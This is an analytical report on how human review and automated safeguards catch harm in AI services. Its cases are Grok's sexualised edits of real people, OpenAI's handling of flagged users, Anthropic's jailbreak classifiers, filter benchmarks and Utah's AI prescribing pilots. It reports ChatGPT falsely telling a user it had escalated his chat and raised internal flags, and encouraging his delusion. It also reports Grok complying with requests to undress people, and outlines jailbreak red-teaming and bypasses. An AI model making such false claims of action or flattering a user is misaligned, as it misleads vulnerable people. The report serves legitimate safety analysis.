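Most of these users didn't need a jailbreak. For *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the Paris nonprofit AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) collected 20,000 of the images and looked at what users had asked for. Common words in the requests included "her", "remove" and "bikini". Grok also carried out plainly worded requests to sexualise teenagers, and one to replace a Nazi flag with that of the terrorist group ISIS, which Bouchaud took as a sign of "insufficient input filtering". These requests were too direct to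 be explained by "adversarial hacking" of Grok's prompts, which Musk said might sometimes produce something unexpected.

Outsiders can only infer from Grok's output which safeguards were missing. It evidently had no effective check that recognised a request to undress someone, and none that compared the edited picture with the original before posting it. It also didn't require any sign that the person in the photo had agreed. Bouchaud found that 97.5% of the replies mentioning Grok on X were under somebody else's post. X had software that matched pictures against a database of known child abuse images, but a newly edited picture has no match there.

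Some employees had seen the problem months earlier. For the *Washington Post* article *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin interviewed more than half a dozen former staff of X and xAI. One person who worked on the image generator had often come across requests to undress people since the spring of 2025, and estimated that Grok complied about 90% of the time. Safety teams at X repeatedly warned managers that the tools could produce illegal images of children and celebrities, and had trouble finding out which team at xAI to contact.

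xAI had plenty of people looking at what Grok produced. Hundreds of "AI tutors" labelled its outputs to improve them. Its AI safety team, which was responsible for preventing major harms such as cyberweapons, had two or three members for most of 2025. These accounts come mostly from anonymous former employees, and neither company answered the newspaper's detailed questions. If they are right, people had recognised the harm well before the surge, but nobody with the authority to change Grok acted on what they saw.

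### How many images, and how fast

Deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh found that Grok generated about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressed images an hour on one day in early January, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). Conger and colleagues estimated that Grok posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. CCDH estimated about 3 million sexualised images in eleven days, including images of men and children, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

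| Count | Period | Sexualised images per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Oh | One day in early January | About 112 |
| Conger and colleagues, women only | 31 December to 8 January | About 139 |
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | About 190 |

CCDH's definition included anyone in swimwear. CCDH also didn't look at the requests, so its total includes both altered photos of real people and pictures of people who don't exist. Both CCDH and the *New York Times* team used AI models to sort the images, though the newspaper's reporters checked a selection by hand. Still, three counts that used different methods were within a factor of two of each other, so the general scale is fairly certain.

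The estimate for children is less exact. CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in a random sample of 20,000 and from this estimated a total of about 23,000 across the whole period. Sampling error alone means the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 19,000 to 28,000.

### Removing posts and banning accounts

X's first official response relied on people and on punishment after the fact. On 3 January its safety team said X removes illegal content, permanently suspends accounts and works with the police where necessary. It added that X would treat users who prompted Grok to make illegal content as if they had uploaded it. Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) pointed out that X had announced no change to Grok itself.

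X was slow to remove images. Bouchaud found most of the collected images still on X on 2 January. According to the Jamaica Gleaner (2026), users who asked X to take down sexual images of themselves apparently got no answer. One of them was Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on X. Even after a post was gone, anyone with the image's direct URL could open it.

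X blocked about 3,500 posts and deleted 600 accounts after the Indian government complained, according to unnamed officials quoted in NDTV's *X Blocks Posts, Deletes Accounts In Big Move Over Grok Obscenity*. At CCDH's estimated rate, Grok would have produced another 3,500 sexualised images in about 18 minutes.

Unlike the private chats in which most jailbreaks happen, these threads were public, and the women in the pictures often saw them. "Immediately delete this", one wrote on 5 January. So X had many reports, but it may have given them low priority. Fontana and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which Qiwei and colleagues reported intimate images to X. After three weeks, X had removed none of the images reported as non-consensual nudity, but it quickly removed those reported as copyright violations.

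X could plausibly have had people check every image before Grok posted it, because an image takes much less time to check than a conversation. Grok was posting about 340 images a minute. At ten seconds per image, keeping up would have required 57 people working at any given moment, or about 226 on duty each day if each reviewed images for six hours. X had 1,059 moderation staff for the European Union alone, down from 2,294 in November 2023, according to Social Media Today, though they also had to moderate the rest of the site.

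In ten seconds, a reviewer could see that a woman in a Grok image was wearing a bikini, but could not find out whether she had agreed to the picture. If each decision took a minute, X would have needed about 1,358 reviewers on duty. Even at ten seconds per image, each reviewer would have seen 2,160 images a day, around half of them sexualised and some of them of children. Stopping Grok from making such pictures would have been far easier.

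### What changed when X restricted Grok

On 8 or 9 January (reports differ), X limited image generation through Grok's account to paying users, and the number of images fell considerably. On 14 January it announced a technical block on editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, including for paying users. Kapoor (2026) reports in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* that X also stopped users from generating such images in countries where they are illegal.

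AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) provides the clearest comparison. In late December, about half of the images from Grok's public account showed people in minimal clothing. By 13–14 January, the share had fallen below 10%. Most of this drop came before X announced the technical block, so X may have started adding limits earlier, or the paywall may have changed who was making requests. Musk's joke was also two weeks old by then, and the bad publicity may have put some users off. Still, it is hard to see how faster removal could have caused such a large drop in two weeks.

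The new limits had obvious gaps. Conger and colleagues found that Grok's public account mostly ignored requests to put women in bikinis but still put them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. AI Forensics could still get images of full nudity and sexual acts from Grok's separate app and website. Nine Reuters reporters describe in *Elon Musk's Grok still produces sexualised images at times* how the chatbot made sexualised pictures even after they warned it that the person had not consented. Grok was no longer flooding X's public pages with these images, but users could still make them elsewhere and post them by hand.

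Fontana and colleagues measured what remained on X between 19 February and 27 March 2026. They collected about 2 million public conversations with Grok and examined roughly 50,000 in which it had generated an image. An AI model flagged 2,643 of these as containing sexual images of real people that a user had explicitly requested. A human annotator read every flagged conversation and confirmed 1,526, about 3% of those examined. In all but 57 of the confirmed conversations, the user referred to the person pictured as somebody else, which suggests but doesn't prove a lack of consent.

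The 3% can't be compared directly with the earlier figure of about half, because the AI Forensics count included anyone in minimal clothing, whatever the user had asked for. The 3% may also be somewhat low. The researchers tested the model on 100 conversations it had flagged and 100 it had not. Judging by their published results, it missed about one case among the 100 unflagged conversations. If 1% of all unflagged conversations were missed cases, there would be about 470 more, but one miss is far too little evidence for a reliable estimate.

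In the same data, 839 users accounted for the 1,526 cases, and nine of those users were responsible for a fifth of them. If reviewers had caught every user's first image immediately, banned the account and kept the user from coming back, they would have prevented 687 of the images, or 45%. The true benefit could be greater, because the sample missed many conversations and some users with one recorded case surely had others. But bans can't prevent the first image, and most of these users appeared in the sample only once.

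Private use of Grok was harder to notice. According to Ars Technica's *Lawsuit* (2026), an amended complaint alleges that one man used Grok to make 7,000 sexually explicit images from a single photo of his stepdaughter. The complaint also alleges that xAI's system intervened only after one especially violent prompt, when it sent a report to the US clearinghouse for child sexual exploitation, which alerted the police. If this is accurate, people acted once they received a report, but only after the software had allowed thousands of images.

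Investigators have not yet settled whether X broke the law. On 26 January 2026, the European Commission opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of Grok (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). It was still pending in early December, when *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reported that none of X's three annual risk reports had mentioned Grok as a risk. One of them classed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". The British regulator's case was also open in October, with no provisional finding (Ofcom, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026).

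Grok is the closest documented case to a service that relied on human enforcement rather than an automated safeguard, but it isn't a fair test of what a good review team could do. X was slow to remove images that people had reported, and xAI had loosened its limits on sexual content to attract users. A more determined company would have removed the images faster, but the women in them and their followers would already have seen them unless the company had stopped Grok from posting them unchecked.

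### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 a ChatGPT user in British Columbia, Jesse Van Rootselaar, described scenarios involving gun violence over several days. OpenAI's automated system flagged the posts. About a dozen employees discussed what to do, and some urged OpenAI's leaders to contact the Canadian police, according to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026). The leaders decided not to. OpenAI banned the account, but the user opened a second one.

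On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, then 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, most of them at the secondary school, and died there by suicide. The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026) reports that OpenAI found the second account only after police released Van Rootselaar's name.

OpenAI has confirmed most of this, including the flag, the ban and the decision not to call the police. The account of the internal debate comes from anonymous sources. The user's conversations had not been made public by late April, so outsiders couldn't judge how alarming they were or whether the employees who wanted to call the police had the stronger case at the time.

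OpenAI said the conversations did not meet its standard for a referral, which required a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". It said it weighs the risk of violence against users' privacy and the distress that an unnecessary police visit can cause a family. This is a serious argument, because attacks are so rare that most reports about users who write equally disturbing messages would probably be false alarms. Some of those users would be writing fiction, and others would be ill and might stop confiding in anyone.

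However, requiring imminent danger works badly with an immediate ban. If a user is dangerous but has not yet chosen a date, the ban ends the conversation in which the company might have learned of one. The user can then continue on a new account, as happened here, or with another company's chatbot. After the ban, OpenAI's reviewers had no way to find out whether the danger was growing.

A report from OpenAI to the police might not have prevented the shooting. Officers had already visited the home several times over mental-health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it. A warning might have persuaded them to look again, or they might just have added it to an existing file. Turki (2026) notes in *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter* that British Columbia's premier, David Eby, said the company had had an opportunity to prevent the attack, which is true in the sense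 that it could have tried to by alerting the police.

OpenAI has since lowered its threshold for referrals. Staff can now refer a case even if the user has not discussed "the target, means, and timing" of an attack. The company brought in mental-health and behavioural experts to help assess flagged conversations, and set up a direct contact with Canada's national police. Ann O'Leary, its vice-president of global policy, told Canadian ministers that the new rules would have led to a referral in this case. Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised to the town in April 2026. The changes were voluntary, and Canada's AI minister said OpenAI's commitments "do not go far enough".

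In March 2026 the mother of a 12-year-old girl who survived the attack with severe brain injuries sued OpenAI in the Supreme Court of British Columbia. Her complaint alleges that ChatGPT helped plan the attack, including by giving information about types of weapons. If this is true, the model's own safeguards also failed. The claim was still unproven when Altman apologised.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that the company's moderation software had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 181 of them with a confidence above 50% and 23 above 90%. They also alleged that the flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April, and that no safeguard ended the conversations or alerted them.

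At a minute each, a person could have read the 23 highest-scoring messages in under half an hour and all 377 in a little over six hours, spread over several months. But OpenAI's reviewers were not yet looking for users in distress. If the complaint is right about the flags, the software had detected the danger, but the company had not assigned anyone to respond.

In its November 2025 answer to the court, OpenAI denied responsibility for Raine's death. It argued that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had been at risk before he used it, and that he had broken its terms, which forbid users to bypass its safety measures and require minors to have a parent's consent. These arguments address blame but don't explain why nobody read the flagged messages, though there are real reasons to hesitate before letting a stranger read a teenager's private chat.

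The flags were also imperfect. The complaint alleges that the last photograph Raine sent to ChatGPT scored 0% for self-harm risk, even though the earlier messages should have made its meaning clear. A human reviewer would probably have understood the photograph in that context, but would never have seen it if review depended on that message getting a high score.

OpenAI later introduced the parental alerts that outside testers found unreliable.

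### A review that never took place

Allan Brooks, a recruiter living near Toronto, spent about three weeks in May 2025 talking to ChatGPT about what he came to believe was a revolutionary mathematical discovery. The chatbot encouraged him throughout. When he realised that the discovery was not real and wanted to report what had happened, ChatGPT told him that it would escalate the conversation to OpenAI for human review and that it had triggered internal flags.

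ChatGPT's assurances to Brooks that it had reported their conversation for review were invented. It had no means of sending the conversation to a reviewer and no information about whether any other system had flagged it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, obtained the full transcript from Brooks and analysed it in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025). OpenAI confirmed to him that ChatGPT can't file such reports.

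False assurances of this kind can themselves do harm, because a user who believes staff are already looking at a problem has less reason to contact them. Brooks did contact OpenAI's support team, but he got several automated messages before he reached a person.

Adler then tested whether software could have detected the problem by running classifiers on a sample of 200 of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. OpenAI had developed the classifiers with the MIT Media Lab and published them a few months earlier. They marked more than 85% of the messages as showing unwavering agreement with Brooks and more than 90% as affirming that he was special. Adler already knew the outcome of the conversation, and he didn't measure how often the classifiers would mark harmless conversations, so an operator couldn't simply send everything they mark to a reviewer. But the pattern was strong and lasted for weeks, so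 a person would have had plenty of time to step in.

### Where each review broke down

The cases went wrong at different points, and some went wrong more than once:

| Case | What software did | What people did | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok on X | Posted the images with few effective checks | Removed some posts and banned some accounts afterwards | Seen too late |
| Warnings inside X before the surge | Not involved | Safety staff identified the risk, managers did not act | Judged correctly and overruled |
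| Tumbler Ridge, first account | Flagged it | Some staff wanted to call the police, leaders declined | Judged correctly and overruled, with hindsight |
| Tumbler Ridge, second account | Did not catch it | Found it after the attack | Never seen in time |
| Raine | Flagged 377 messages, allegedly | Read none of them in time, as far as is known | Never seen |
| Brooks | Sent no alert that anyone is known to have received | Heard about it from Brooks himself | Never seen in time |

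The Grok case is the most relevant to substitution, because X relied on removal and bans to do what limits on generation could have done. In Brooks's case, nobody was looking for that kind of harm, and without a flag no reviewer had a reason to open his conversation. The same is true of the second Tumbler Ridge account, where experienced staff who had discussed the user months earlier did not know that she had returned.

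The first Tumbler Ridge account and the Raine case show only that human review can fail even when the software works. A lower threshold or a reviewer assigned to self-harm flags might have changed what happened, so the cases are weak evidence against human review in general. They give even less support for doing without the software, because reviewers at a service as large as ChatGPT would almost certainly never have come across either user without it.

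The table has no clear example of a reviewer who read a dangerous conversation and mistook it for a harmless one. The case of OpenAI's leaders doesn't qualify because, by the company's account, they applied the existing rule correctly, and it changed the rule afterwards. Another lawsuit, mentioned by The Next Web, alleges that OpenAI ignored three warnings about a dangerous user, one of them an internal flag for mass casualties, but it is unclear from the allegation whether anyone misread the conversations. Such misjudgements are probably much more common than these cases suggest. When a reviewer dismisses a flag by mistake, outsiders learn of it only if someone later gets hurt, connects the injury to a chat and persuades the company or a court to release the record.

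## How well do automated safeguards do the job, and what do they miss?

A classifier's mistakes are easier to count than a reviewer's, because its developer can run it on thousands of labelled examples and repeat the test after every change. But the developer often sells the product the classifier protects, and so has an interest in good results. This is true of Anthropic, the source of most of the detailed figures on jailbreak classifiers, though it paid outsiders to attack its system and published what they found.

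### Training a classifier on written rules

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic builds classifiers to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The team starts with a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules for what to allow, such as explaining high-school chemistry, and what to block, such as purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training then writes questions and answers for each category. Software translates and paraphrases these examples and rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks, so the classifier learns to recognise the same content in many forms. The team also adds harmless questions from contractors to make the classifier less likely to treat all chemistry as suspicious.

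The team uses these examples to train two language models as classifiers, one for inputs and one for outputs. After each token (a word or part of a word), the output classifier scores how likely the full answer is to be harmful. If the score crosses the threshold, the service stops the answer there. To cover a new kind of harm, the team rewrites the constitution and retrains the classifiers.

### Choosing the threshold

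Suppose that the example service's operator could choose among three thresholds for its classifier:

| Score needed to block | Harmful conversations blocked | Harmful conversations missed | Harmless conversations blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70 | 30 | 500 |
| Medium | 90 | 10 | 4,000 |
| Low | 97 | 3 | 20,000 |

Moving from the medium threshold to the low one stops seven more harmful conversations a day but blocks 16,000 more harmless ones, or about 2,300 for each extra catch. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad the harm is. Let p be the probability that a conversation is harmful, H the cost of missing a harmful one, and C the cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking is better on average when

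p × H > (1 − p) × C

If blocking a harmless conversation is as bad as missing a harmful one, the operator should block conversations that are more likely than not to be harmful. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad, it should block any conversation with more than about a 0.1% chance of harm. A service can therefore reasonably refuse many innocent questions about dangerous viruses while helping nearly everyone who wants to write a murder scene.

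H is hard to estimate for a biological weapon. Sharma and colleagues instead set limits on wrongful refusals and chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits. One limit allowed the classifiers to raise the rate of wrongful refusals by at most half a percentage point on a collection of real multi-turn conversations.

### The attacks of 2025

Anthropic first tested a prototype by inviting 405 people to attack it through HackerOne, a company that runs paid searches for security flaws. About 183 took an active part and spent more than 3,000 hours trying to make Claude answer ten forbidden questions. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most questions in a subject. None of the 113 reports participants submitted showed Claude answering all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

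The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, which made it far too strict to sell. In the example service, that would be 440,000 refusals a day. One reported attack, which at first looked like a universal jailbreak, exploited a fault in the surrounding software. The software kept sending the user up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer. An operator therefore has to test the whole service, not just the classifier.

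The team then built a more practical version with a longer list of allowed content, new thresholds and a smaller model. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the web page that accompanies the paper, reports a test with 10,000 software-generated jailbreak prompts. The classifiers cut the share of prompts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. They raised the cost of running the model by 23.7% and the share of real conversations refused by 0.38 percentage points. The refusal figure is a rough estimate because it rests on about 19 extra refusals among 5,000 conversations.

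Human attackers did better than those prompts. In February 2025 Anthropic put a guarded model online for a week and challenged the public to get it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants who got past at least one question spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge. Nobody got past all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, and one of them had found a universal jailbreak.

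The challenge was easier than a real attack in some ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, which a would-be poisoner could learn only by trying the recipe. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. But a real attacker can keep trying for longer than a week. If someone tried 50 unrelated jailbreaks, each with a 4.4% chance of success, the chance that at least one would work would be about 90%.

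Still, the classifiers would catch far more than unaided reviewers. Even if real attempts succeeded ten times as often as the test prompts, the classifiers would stop more than half of them before the user had the full answer. The example service's 14 reviewers, working from a random sample, would catch 0.4% of harmful conversations, and only afterwards.

### A cheaper successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic looked for weaknesses in its own system and rebuilt it. The old output classifier checked the answer without the question, so it could miss an answer in coded language. The team replaced the input classifier with an exchange classifier, which checks each answer together with the question. This made the system harder to jailbreak but required 50% more compute.

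To reduce computation, the team had a small classifier screen every exchange and pass only suspicious ones to a larger classifier. In the final version, the small classifier is a linear probe, a simple formula that turns the main model's activations into a score. The main model already computes these activations to write its answer, so the probe adds almost no computation. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the system combines both scores to decide.

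Paid attackers tested all four versions. A jailbreak counted as high-risk if it got detailed answers to more than five of the eight target questions.

| System | High-risk jailbreaks found | Attempts | Real traffic refused | Computing cost, old system = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two language-model classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 28 |
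| Final version, with the probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The new system clearly uses much less compute than the old one. The gain in security is less certain, because attackers made fewer attempts on the final version. At the old system's rate, they would have found about 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks in 198,000 attempts, but they found one. If the two systems were equally vulnerable, a result at least this favourable to the new one would occur by chance about 15% of the time. The target questions and rewards also changed between some of the tests.

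Nobody in the paid programme found a universal jailbreak for the version with two language-model classifiers, but outside experts did, with automated tools and a lot of effort. No one had found one for the final version when the paper came out.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final version adds about 1% to computation and that its refusal rate of 0.05% is 87% lower than the 2025 figure of 0.38%. The drop is only about a third if the old system's rate was 0.073%, the figure Cunningham and colleagues give. At 0.05%, the example service would refuse only 500 conversations a day. But these classifiers cover only weapons, and an operator that wanted to block fraud, abuse images or encouragement of self-harm would need others.

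### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. The company considered the model's abilities in biology and cybersecurity so dangerous that it set the classifiers to block many requests it knew were probably harmless. It calls this a safety margin. A blocked request goes to a less capable Claude model, so the user usually still gets an answer. Wrongful blocks therefore do less harm, which makes a stricter threshold easier to justify.

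Researchers at Amazon soon found a way around the cybersecurity safeguards. On 12 June the US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone until 1 July. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. The company considered the bypass minor because weaker models could find the same software flaws. It also wrote that US government testers agreed its safeguards were "extraordinarily strong", though this is Anthropic's account of their judgement.

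Fable 5 launched with almost every biology query blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that in August the company rewrote the constitution, retrained the classifier and cut these blocks by about 85% in its own tests. So two months after launch, Anthropic was willing to allow most of what it had first blocked. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model.

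Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released that September, reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch and no evidence of a jailbreak of "critical" severity. Critical is the highest of five levels on a scale Anthropic drafted for cybersecurity jailbreaks, so this does not rule out less serious jailbreaks.

Outsiders find it hard to settle claims that a model has been jailbroken. Convincing proof of a serious jailbreak would contain the dangerous answer, which a responsible researcher would not publish. Kovacs reported in SecurityWeek that Anthropic rejected one researcher's claim to have jailbroken Fable 5. The company said that some of the outputs had not come from that model and that the rest contained only general information that was already public.

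Anthropic also looks for misuse that the blocks miss. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude assesses the safety of each conversation right after it responds and gives it a priority score for human review. On Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Because the method was measured against another classifier, these figures leave out harm that both missed. The method also uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified.

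At that rate, the example service would wrongly flag about 10,000 conversations a day. This is twice what its 14 reviewers can read, so they would depend on the priority scores to choose which flagged conversations to read.

### Filters that other operators can use

Few operators can build a system like Anthropic's, but many could add a ready-made filter. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, tested six of these filters against ten kinds of jailbreak on seven models. Earlier studies had usually attacked models with no filter on the prompt or the answer. The researchers work at universities and research institutes in Germany and China, so their results are a useful check on the developers' own figures.

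The filters made a large difference. One attack worked 97% of the time on GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, but five of the six filters caught essentially every attempt. Another attack worked 71% of the time on the newer GPT-4o. The share of those attempts that got past both checks was 2% with o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, as the filter, 13% with Meta's Llama Guard and 41% with OpenAI's moderation tool. The sixth filter, GradSafe, checks only prompts and missed every attempt.

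Adding a second check also helps less than it would if the two checks made independent mistakes, because they tend to miss some of the same cases, as two human reviewers do. Llama Guard caught 39% of that attack's prompts and 85% of the answers. If its mistakes on prompts and answers were independent, 9% of attempts would have got past both checks, but 13% did.

Xin and colleagues also ran the filters on 417 plainly worded harmful prompts and 417 harmless prompts on matching topics:

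| Filter | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 77% | 5% |
| Llama Guard | 96% | 6% |
| InjecGuard | 46% | 6% |
| GradSafe | 98% | 12% |
| o3 | 99% | 14% |
| PromptGuard | 100% | 100% |

PromptGuard also caught nearly every jailbreak in most of the tests, but it flagged every harmless prompt too. Blocking all prompts would stop every jailbreak, so a catch rate is meaningful only alongside the false-positive rate from the same test.

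Even Llama Guard's 6% rate would produce about 60,000 wrongful flags a day in the example service if its traffic were like the test prompts. Ordinary traffic would produce far fewer, because the researchers chose harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones, such as a request for the history of bomb technology.

The filters cost much less than human reviewers. Llama Guard took about 0.03 seconds per conversation. The slower o3 took about seven seconds and cost roughly one cent, compared with 44 cents for a human reviewer at the wage assumed earlier.

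These results probably overestimate how well the same filters would do against a determined attacker today, because the models are old and most of the attacks were not designed to beat filters. Participants in Anthropic's public challenge, by contrast, knew they faced classifiers and changed their methods until something worked.

### YouTube in 2020

YouTube made the opposite substitution in March 2020, when software took over work that people had been doing. Software normally flagged suspicious videos and people checked many of the flags, clearing millions of videos each quarter. Then Covid-19 led the company to send its reviewers home. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) explains that the company chose to let the software remove more videos by itself, rather than remove only what the remaining reviewers had time to check, and accepted that it would take down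 some innocent videos.

TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* gives the number of removals, and The Independent's *YouTube removes record number of videos as human moderators replaced by AI* gives the appeals:

| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 5.6 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated | about 41,000 | 161,000 |
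| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |

Users appealed about 3% of removals in both quarters, but their appeals succeeded twice as often in the second. That strongly suggests the software made more mistakes than the usual mix of software and people. The number of wrongful removals is unknown, because most users never appealed and those who did probably had better cases than the rest.

The absence of reviewers was only part of the cause. YouTube also chose to remove more doubtful videos. Removals more than tripled in violent extremism and child safety, where it accepted the most errors. The company tried to limit the damage by putting more staff on appeals and not issuing penalties for most videos that no person had reviewed. It later brought back human moderators to check potentially harmful videos, according to Search Engine Journal.

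Classifiers have improved greatly since 2020, so the error rates are a poor guide to current systems. But YouTube learned of these mistakes because creators noticed their videos were gone and could ask for a human review, while a chatbot user who is refused will more often just rephrase the question or leave.

### Where software is weakest

New attacks remain the most obvious weakness. A classifier learns from examples, and attackers look for inputs that the examples don't cover. In both the public challenge and the Fable 5 case, people found a gap within a week. A classifier also covers only the harms that its developer thought to include. One trained only to detect weapons content, for example, would not have stopped Grok from generating images of real people undressed.

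Missing context is harder to fix with more training. A criminal and a security firm hired by a network's owner may send the same request for help breaking into the network. Anthropic tries to block many such requests in Fable for all users. Organisations in security and biomedical research can apply for Mythos, a version of the same model with looser safeguards (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The company then decides whom to trust before the conversation starts, because a classifier that sees only the text can't distinguish legitimate users from criminals.

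Classifiers probably work less well in smaller languages, and average figures can hide this. Sharma and colleagues included translations in their training data, which should help. But the quality of Claude's writing varies by language, and a classifier built from such a model may vary in the same way. If 1% of the example service's harmful conversations were in one language and the classifier missed all of them, its overall recall would fall only from 90% to about 89%. To notice the problem, the operator would have to test that language separately, with examples that a fluent speaker had checked.

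Models with downloadable weights come without the developer's filters. Anyone can run a copy on their own computers, and a company that offers one as a service has to add the filters itself. Relying on the model's training alone would be unwise. In Xin and colleagues' tests, four attacks each succeeded more than 90% of the time against Mistral 7B, a small downloadable model, with no filter in place.

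Such a company has one advantage over firms that rent a model through an API, because it can read the model's activations and train a probe on them. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on Gemma 3 27B, a downloadable Google model, needs about 377,000 calculations per token, compared with about eight billion for a small separate classifier. The company would still have to collect good examples of harmful and harmless conversations to train the probe. A person who runs the model at home can leave the probe out, and no reviewer will see the conversation either.

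## What can people do that software cannot, and how do the two work together?

Human review can work without automated safeguards when there is little enough output for people to read it all, the output can wait for approval, the reviewers know the subject well, and someone can undo the mistakes they let through. A popular chatbot fails at least the first two conditions. Some narrower services can meet all four, at least while they are small.

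### Acne prescriptions in Utah

In October 2026 a company called Nolla Health announced that its app could prescribe acne treatment to adults in Utah without a doctor's visit. The patient fills in a questionnaire and scans their face, and within about 15 minutes the AI produces a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription. Utah allows this under a programme that relaxes state rules for a limited time so that regulators can gather evidence. Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* and ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describe three stages:

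| Stage | Patients | What physicians do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100, over at least four weeks | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before it goes out |
| 2 | Up to 500, over at least eight weeks | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a monthly sample of at least 10%, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation |

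ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports shorter intervals between reviews, with daily reviews in the second stage and a weekly sample in the third. To move up a stage, the company needs 95% agreement between the AI and the physicians, no serious adverse events, and the state's written approval.

The first stage meets all the conditions for human review. It covers 100 patients over at least four weeks, an average of at most 25 a week. Acne treatment can wait a day or two, licensed physicians do the reviewing, and a patient whose skin reacts badly to a cream can stop using it.

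Even here, automated safeguards provide much of the protection. The AI can choose only from a short list of approved treatments that patients put on their skin, so it can't order a dangerous pill. The system also blocks or refers anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne. Because of these limits, a physician who approves a prescription carelessly can do fairly little damage. Without them, physicians would have to notice every unsuitable drug and every patient who shouldn't take it.

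The state deliberately chose an easy case. Under its policy, it is less willing to allow a test when a wrong answer would do more harm or the harm would be harder to undo. So far, it has kept emergency care and controlled substances out of the prescribing pilots.

Passing the first stage would be only modest evidence that the AI is safe. If one patient in 100 had a serious adverse event, there would still be a 37% chance of seeing none among the first 100. High agreement could also mean that the physicians had started to defer to the AI. The American College of Physicians similarly objected to an older Utah pilot, in which Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions, because agreement rates alone don't establish that such a tool is safe to use independently.

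Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the first five months of that pilot. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the rest, the physician wanted more information, so a second physician reviewed the case. The second physician thought the first had asked for too much in most of these cases, and in total at least one physician approved 97% of the AI's recommendations. The AI referred the other 28% of cases to a physician, who considered about a third of these referrals too cautious. The sample was small and the physicians work for Doctronic, so the state has begun an independent review.

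Human approval also persuaded the regulators to keep the pilot running. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked them to suspend it. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), mainly because a physician was still reviewing every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. That argument will no longer apply once the AI can send renewals directly to the pharmacist. To reach that stage, Doctronic originally needed 250 prescriptions in total, but the state has since raised the requirement to 250 within each group of medications. Under the old rule, common drugs could have made up nearly all of the 250, so the AI could have begun sending renewals for a rarer drug directly after almost no testing on it.

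### Investigations, intent and the police

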